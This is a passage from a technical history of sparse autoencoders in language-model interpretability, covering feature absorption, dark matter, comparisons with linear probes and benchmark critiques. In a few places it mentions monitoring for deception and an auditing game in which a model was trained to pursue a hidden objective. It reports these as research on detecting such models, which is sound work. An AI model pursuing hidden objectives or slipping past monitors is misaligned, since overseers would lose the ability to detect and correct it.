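In October, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that random points were too weak a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and purely random directions don't reflect this. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two unrelated activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of features the model uses. These changes generally affected the predictions about as much as the SAE's error did, although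 the match varied between layers for reasons they could not explain.

This makes the errors less mysterious, but if an SAE's error does as much damage as a random mixture of real features, it probably contains information the model needs. The new baseline also weakened Jack Lindsey's earlier evidence that models are especially sensitive to SAE latents. Like Lindsey, Lee and Heimersheim found that models were more sensitive to SAE directions than to purely random ones. But compared with their own baseline, directions from some SAEs had a larger effect and directions from others had a smaller one.

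Other researchers studied what SAEs failed to capture, which they called dark matter. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah used the term for features too rare for an SAE to learn. The Sonnet dictionaries had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as Anthropic had found. He thought the rarest might be impossible to recover without far more efficient methods.

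Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the term for everything an SAE fails to explain. They tested whether a linear map $B$ could predict the SAE's error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it typically predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. This suggests that SAEs largely miss whole subspaces of the activations. The unpredictable part was more worrying. In the middle layers, it remained a roughly constant share of the variance as dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs trained on it alone reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were harder to interpret, yet it harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

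If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will eventually stop helping. This would fit OpenAI's estimate that no amount of compute would bring the unexplained share for GPT-4 below 9%. A slower, more accurate encoder barely reduced the unpredictable part, while adding information from SAEs earlier in the model reduced it more.

### Latents with gaps

A latent can also be wrong in a way that reconstruction scores cannot reveal. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is easy to check. They trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's activations, then looked for the Gemma Scope latents that best matched each probe.

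One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe could detect the S and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which fired on "short" and "SHORT", supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its component along the probe's "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

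Chanin and colleagues found that switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand, switching the latent off made little difference. The model's information about the letter was therefore inside a latent that a reader would have labelled "short". The team called this feature absorption.

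The sparsity penalty causes absorption for the same reason it favoured merging "the" and "physics". The word "short" always starts with S, so if the "short" latent's direction includes "starts with S", that latent can reproduce both features on its own, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is lower.

The team confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing exactly when both occurred.

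Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it, and changing the size or sparsity did not get rid of it. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Absorption matters most for monitoring, because a latent for deception could look reliable in all its top examples and still miss the cases that a more specialised latent has absorbed.

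Anthropic had already found gaps in its own showcase latents. For the July update, its researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for ones that were highly relevant to a concept. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper did not respond at all to most of the passages about their subjects. The brain science latent, for example, was silent throughout a passage about why nerve fibres do not grow through scar tissue. (There were too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent.)

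Anthropic suggested that several latents may together represent a broad topic. As evidence, it cited another latent that often fired near the word "brain" where the main one did not. But it could not explain all the clear examples this way, and acknowledged that the dictionaries might be missing much of what Sonnet represents.

### No single list of features

A complete list of features would be most useful if there were only one correct list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs produce a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

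To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had lacked that information, and if the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented it. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the one with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. Small SAEs therefore omit some information entirely and represent other information more coarsely.

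The sparsity penalty caused a different problem in larger SAEs by encouraging them to merge features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE with enough latents learns a latent for "blue square" instead of the more basic "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o mini read descriptions of the parts and picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

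The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and a direction that someone can split into readable parts might still act as a single unit in the model. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE would find the true features. The group recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and wrote that SAEs "may still be useful tools" even if they do not find canonical units.

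SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

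Even with nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable, so any single SAE probably misses many interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, although TopK had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap with smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2, so the amount of overlap depends heavily on the SAE's design.

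Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a full list of the features the model uses. Such a division can still help someone explore a model, but it is less suited to enumerative safety, because two researchers could audit the same model using substantially different lists of latents.

### Features that form circles

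SAEs also assume that each feature has a single direction. In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found exceptions by looking at groups of latents with similar directions (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). One group in GPT-2 Small responded to days of the week. When the researchers plotted what the group contributed to the activations, the days lay in order around a circle. Months and the years of the 20th century also formed circles.

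They then checked whether models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 was too weak for the task, but Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly. The team numbered the days and gave day $\alpha$ the point

$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin \frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

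The researchers took the model's activation for "Monday", moved its point on the circle to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average value. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. The circle therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the model used in those layers.

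Olah replied in the July update that the linear representation hypothesis had mixed up two claims. One is that every feature has a single direction, and the other is that features add together and a stronger feature is a longer vector. He thought the second claim mattered much more, and circles are compatible with it. If the second claim were false, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as what a model's weights mean. The Engels group agreed with this distinction and changed its paper's title to say "one-dimensionally linear".

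Olah also suggested that if the days of the week form a real circle rather than seven separate features, a time such as midnight on Tuesday should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report this kind of pattern in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. But they found few other readable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. SAEs helped find the circles, so the circles are not evidence that SAEs fail, but they do show that someone who reads latents one at a time can miss how the latents fit together.

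### Readable latents in random transformers

An SAE might find patterns in text that have little to do with what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in October 2023 by training an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would. However, their automated scores did not reflect this difference.

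When Neuronpedia launched its SAE platform in March 2024, a reader raised the same question, asking how its developers would notice if SAEs were revealing structure in the data rather than in the network. One developer pointed to Anthropic's check and called for more experiments like it. The developer was unsure what evidence would separate the two, because a model can also be expected to represent the structure of its data.

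In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol ran a much larger test. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed trained models random noise in place of token vectors, with new noise each time a token appeared. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then judge from each description whether the tokens marked in a passage showed where the latent was active.

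The latents of the random and trained models got similar scores, while the control did far worse. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar for both kinds of model.

Heap and colleagues suggested that random models have readable latents because text is already sparse, and a random network largely preserves this. Suppose the input vector is $Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly absent features and $D$ contains their directions. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix $W$, the result is

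$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps, but most of this structure survived in a small example that included one.

The experiment shows that good automated scores are not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. But the latents in trained and random models differed. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. This agrees with what Anthropic's researchers had seen by reading latents themselves. The scores also do not measure how latents affect the output, so the results do not weaken the causal evidence for the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge latents. Researchers ran stricter comparisons with random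 baselines in 2026.

### Whether sparsity is the right goal

These problems raised the question of whether SAEs were optimising for the right thing. The reader who objected to Sharkey's *Sparsify* agenda in April 2024 offered to bet that mild improvements to SAEs would not yield explanations that people could understand and that preserved more than 75% of the training compute behind part of a model. Passing 75% would mean that, if researchers applied the method to the whole model, the result would perform as well as a model trained with more than three quarters of the compute. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which came out two months later, preserved only about a tenth of the compute, even though it replaced the activations in just one place and used reconstructions, not written explanations.

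The reader saw about a 5% chance that researchers would fully explain models from the bottom up before AI massively sped up research. The reader still considered the work a decent bet, but worried that many people thought the field was much further along than its results showed. Sharkey replied that he was not fully convinced that SAEs were the final answer either. In his agenda, he had invited others to look for a better criterion than sparsity, although he did not plan to work on this himself.

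Lewis Smith, in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questioned the more basic assumption that everything in an activation is a sum of linear features. As Engels and colleagues summarise his argument, the evidence supports only a weak hypothesis, that some features are linear. Steering and probing have found many directions that matter, but this does not show that such directions account for the whole activation.

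The reader had also asked for a task that would show whether SAEs work well enough to build on, and Stephen Casper would make a similar request the following month. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), first released in 2024, offered one. It used GPT-2 Small and the task from the Pythia study, in which the model has to name the person being given something. Other researchers had already worked out which attention heads matter for this task and what information they use.

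The team used this knowledge to build a dictionary from labelled examples. The direction for "Mary" as the correct answer, for instance, is the average activation $a$ over sentences where she is the answer, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

SAEs trained on ordinary text and SAEs trained only on these sentences both had readable latents for the task. Some of those trained only on these sentences could also change the names in the model's activations about as well as the labelled dictionary could. This was a good result for SAEs, but it covered only one task, which researchers already understood unusually well. The team also saw SAEs split what seemed to be one concept into many latents.

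### Why the work continued

By the second half of 2024, leading advocates were discussing these problems openly. In July, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. He listed five further hurdles but saw "a lot of cause for optimism", partly because researchers could work on them in parallel. In December, Nanda (2024) gave an invited talk titled *Sparse Autoencoders* and subtitled "Assessing the evidence" at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. He discussed how well SAEs had worked over the past year, their biggest problems and what the field should do next.

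The doubts did not slow the work at first, partly because most of them gave researchers an idea for a new project. After Gurnee's result, for instance, researchers could try to make reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, and by May 2024 Braun and others had trained "end-to-end" SAEs to do this directly. Lee and Heimersheim then had new SAEs to test, and could publish their finding that the directions in these SAEs did not affect the output more than those in ordinary SAEs. Chanin and colleagues hoped that meta-SAEs or methods designed for hierarchies of features might solve absorption, and researchers could try a fix on their four-feature example first.

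Critics also needed SAEs for their experiments. Gurnee used Bloom's dictionaries, and the studies of absorption and dark matter both relied on Gemma Scope. So even papers about flaws in SAEs increased the amount of SAE research, and a student who found a flaw had learned the tools and had a reason to keep using them.

Most of these studies also compared SAEs with an ideal, either a perfect reconstruction or a unique list of features. It was easy to accept that a young method fell short of that ideal, as long as no other method did better. Chanin and colleagues' probes did identify the first letters of words better than any latent, but that task had no practical use.

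## Tests against simpler methods and the reassessment, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025, researchers had shown that people could understand many SAE latents and that changing a latent could change what a model writes, but they had rarely tested whether SAEs did any job better than simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) listed three earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each covering a single example, and two in which SAEs had performed worse than alternatives.

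Researchers were drawn to practical tasks because they could use them to test SAEs without a list of a model's true features. If SAEs reveal the concepts a model uses, they should help people perform tasks with it. Between January and March 2025, three groups published such tests, all using SAEs from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection.

### Linear probes

The main competitor was the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose someone wants to detect harmful requests. They collect requests, label each one as harmful or harmless, and record the activation $x$ that each produces at one place in the model. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

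$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation points along it. Fitting a few thousand weights takes very little computing power. An even simpler method, difference in means, skips the fitting and uses the average activation with the property minus the average without it.

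Similarly, an SAE latent multiplies the activation by a row of weights and applies a threshold. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. To build a classifier from an SAE, a researcher uses labelled examples to pick the latents that best match the property.

The probe has an advantage because it uses the activation directly, while an SAE computes its latents from the activation and cannot add information to it. But a probe with thousands of free weights can learn accidental patterns. If every harmful request in the training data happened to end with a full stop, the probe might learn to detect full stops. Researchers hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would avoid such mistakes and do better on unfamiliar data.

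The usual metric for these classifiers is AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of the text, found the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. They repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

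They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result can easily make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They asked whether this practitioner would get better test results if SAE probes were among the available methods.

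With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score if that option wins on the validation data by chance. SAEs were not expected to help much under such easy conditions, so the group also tried between 2 and 1,024 training examples, unequal classes, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these settings.

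They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. For one task, the group trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase, a limitation not indicated by its description, "mentions of living rooms".

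Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024, on a single biology-related dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the group added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on weak baselines.

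SAEs seemed more useful for finding mistakes in datasets. One latent responded to ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of these disagreements were due to errors in CoLA's labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Checking where logistic regression disagreed with the labels also revealed labelling errors, but the latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

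An SAE can also separate patterns in a dataset that a probe would combine, and Neuronpedia already had descriptions of many latents. Both are convenient, but the group had twice credited SAEs with a discovery and then made the same discovery with simpler tools.

The same study compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Its authors included Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Joshua Engels, all of whom had worked on SAEs, so they probably didn't set out to discredit the method. They called their study a single data point, and noted that even a perfect list of a model's features might not improve probes much.

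### AxBench and the replies

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tested steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a natural candidate latent. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and the group added 72 that did not. The detection test also included difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense.

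For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore gets no credit for an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question. These are average results for two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

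| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
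| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model in a prompt to include the concept steered it more than five times as well as SAEs did. A classifier that only counts words, and uses nothing from inside the model, detected concepts far better than latents chosen by their descriptions and almost as well as latents chosen with labelled examples. This is a poor result for SAEs, but it also suggests that many concepts could be identified from the vocabulary of the artificial passages alone.

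Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from bad descriptions, since using labelled examples to choose latents raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss abstract concepts. But better detection did not bring better steering, as linear probes were among the best detectors and steered even worse than SAEs.

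Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had often steered with the wrong latents. Researchers usually name a latent after the text that activates it, but its effect on the output can be quite different. One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer promoted words for hair, although the text that activated it did not match those words. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

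To find latents that make the model produce particular words, Arad and colleagues gave it a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and increased the activation of one latent at a time. They checked whether the words that the latent's direction should promote became more likely. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Latents that responded strongly to a word were rarely good at making the model produce it. Most of the latents that were good at this were in later layers.

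SAEs had scored 0.19 and 0.14 for steering in AxBench's tests on two layers of Gemma 2 9B. With the strictest filter, Arad's group reached 0.55 and 0.47, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 for LoRA and about 1.07 for prompting. The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, because the group's SAEs scored 0.29 and 0.39 without it. The filter also doesn't help with concepts that have no good latent, and the filtered averages leave out every latent that failed the test, while the AxBench figures cover all 500 concepts.

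Jørgensen and Hansen improved the descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. With these labels, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, though prompting remained better. They concluded that AxBench had understated how well SAEs perform, but they called steering a form of "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products. In their view, steering is mainly useful for research, because it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

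Researchers are still working on how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores doesn't give the best steering, and suggested also using similar latents produced by feature splitting. The replies to AxBench show that it underestimated SAEs, but none of them made SAEs the best way to get a model to talk about a chosen subject.

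### DeepMind changes course

The test that attracted the most attention came from Google DeepMind, which had one of the largest SAE teams. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there posted results from a project on whether SAEs were useful in practice. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, such as finding out whether a model is deceptive, the methods should already make something new possible.

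They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, which matters outside interpretability and on which they thought SAEs might have an edge. The training set had 4,046 harmful and harmless requests. Another 3,850, largely from different sources, tested whether a classifier would still work on unfamiliar data. All the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and also worked on new requests of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had expected the sparse probe to generalise better than the linear probe because it used fewer and more meaningful inputs.

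They checked whether the SAEs were at a disadvantage because Gemma Scope had not used the model's own chat responses as training data. Further training on such responses closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by less than 0.002 on requests similar to the training data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

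Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case sparse probes would do poorly even with a perfect SAE. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or they might have represented misleading patterns as clearly as the relevant ones, so that training a sparse probe would not favor the relevant ones.

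SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. While looking for latents that separated the two classes, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so its near-perfect score was partly due to an SAE. The team thought it could have found the problem by other means, as Kantamneni's group had with its datasets.

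After these results, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". Besides their own results, they cited the studies by Kantamneni's and Wu's groups, another study in which SAEs had been poor at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and known flaws such as absorption. The SAE successes they knew of were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. They wrote that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods.

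The team planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several while moving on to other subjects, including models that researchers deliberately train to deceive and comparisons between models. But they no longer expected SAEs or closely related methods to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They thought the large investment had made the most sense when such a transformation seemed likely.

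They also asked researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on known flaws. As an example, the post described a fix for the very frequent latents in JumpReLU SAEs. An L0 penalty depends only on how often latents fire on average, so it treats two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens the same as one that fires on 19% and another on 1%. The team added a penalty on squared frequencies, which sum to $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ in the first case and $0.19^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.036$ in the second. This removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstructions slightly worse, so it would have scored worse if judged only by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

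### Losing faith in SAEs or in interpretability

In the comments on the post, Marks, who had led *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the harmful-request experiment gave little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, Marks argued, a classifier that uses only a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

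He thought poor reconstructions and vague latents were reasons to lose confidence in SAEs, but that an ordinary classifier beating an SAE was a reason to think the task didn't require interpretability. He counted linear probes as ordinary classifiers unless someone interpreted the direction they found. When someone does, as Kantamneni's group did to find errors in datasets, the probe's success counts against SAEs but not against interpretability.

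A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. The team member considered a small gap acceptable, but thought a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter had lost confidence in interpretability more broadly and mostly moved to other work.

One reader thought the experiment was unfair because it started from a human definition of harm. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE could represent that concept perfectly but still do badly on human labels. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether SAEs explain a model, but a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs a detector that matches its own definition.

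Marks also disagreed that interpretability is valuable mainly for finding unexpected problems, and attributed only about 35% of its expected value to that use. He saw more value in cases where people know about a problem but can't collect data that isolates it. His group meant SHIFT, a method for removing the effect of gender from a profession classifier, for such cases. A linear probe for gender would need the missing data, so none of the three tests covered this use. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since people who can afford interpretability research can usually afford to create the data.

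### The auditing game, transcoders and Gemma Scope 2

Anthropic continued to use SAEs and related methods. In March 2025, it described an auditing game in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools available to them. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Smith and colleagues singled out this kind of investigation as a promising use of SAEs.

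The result did not show that SAEs were necessary. Marks, who worked on the game, wrote that semantic search had turned out to be a good alternative. Semantic search looks for text by its meaning and does not use the model's activations. Marks took this mainly as evidence that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

The same month, Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits with transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had used for this purpose in 2024. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using a small number of active latents:

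$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - b_d - W_d f(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

This makes circuits easier to trace. With SAEs, the effect of one latent on a later one usually passes through neurons, so researchers have to estimate it separately for each input. A transcoder replaces the neurons. If latent $i$ has direction $d_i$, and a latent $j$ in a later layer reads the residual stream with weights $e_j$, then latent $i$ directly adds

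$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the raw value of latent $j$, apart from the effect of normalisation. If $f_i = 2$ and $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$, it adds 1. The number $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text. Attention layers can also carry information between tokens, and this formula leaves them out.

Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets one latent contribute to the outputs of several layers. The team used it to draw graphs of how latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. For example, when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, latents for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made the model end that line with a different rhyme. The team reported that the graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

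One commenter on DeepMind's post liked these papers partly because their methods allowed some manual adjustment of the graphs and did not depend on finding the one true set of features. Another called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would provide direct value for safety. Transcoders can share the flaws of SAEs because they learn sparse dictionaries in much the same way. The DeepMind team had included them in its pessimistic forecast.

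DeepMind also continued to work on SAEs. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its newer Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The release fits the team's earlier statement that SAEs would remain part of its toolkit.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In *Position*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they argued that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

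In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers chose the concept in advance. Kantamneni's group looked for mentions of basketball players, and AxBench tested ways to make models talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the tasks that the paper counts as successes, the goal was to find the concept. In one study, researchers looked for concepts in news headlines that predict how many people will click, and Anthropic used circuit tracing to study what Claude represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher can't name it beforehand, even if it is familiar. For instance, a researcher who understands surprise may not know that it predicts clicks.

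John Pressman had made a similar argument in 2024, when Stephen Casper criticised Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The argument is that SAEs can be useful even when a probe outperforms them, because a researcher can search an SAE's latents for the ones that predict an outcome.

However, simpler methods can also make discoveries. Semantic search did well in the auditing game, and logistic regression found the errors in CoLA. A commenter on DeepMind's post had already noted that nobody had established whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that only look at a model's text. Peng and colleagues' paper shows that SAEs can discover useful concepts, but not whether they are usually the best way to do so. Movva, who co-wrote the paper, was also the first author of the headline study, which is one of its two main examples.

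### Random directions and noisy benchmarks

In 2026, researchers examined the tests used to evaluate SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues had found that three of four SAE designs missed over 90% of the known features in artificial data. They also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but prevented parts of these SAEs from learning.

In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE could learn. In another, the encoder weights stayed random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the usual scores reward meaningful features, normal SAEs should clearly beat all three. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

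| Score | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a one-latent probe (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the normal one scored 0.90.

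The soft-frozen results sound worse for SAEs than they are. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ and still point substantially towards a feature $t$ at right angles to it:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.1 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a lot, so its high scores do not show that random directions are good enough.

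The versions with fully random parts are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The results from one-latent probes are more troubling, because a random decoder did as well as a trained one. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues presented their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method.

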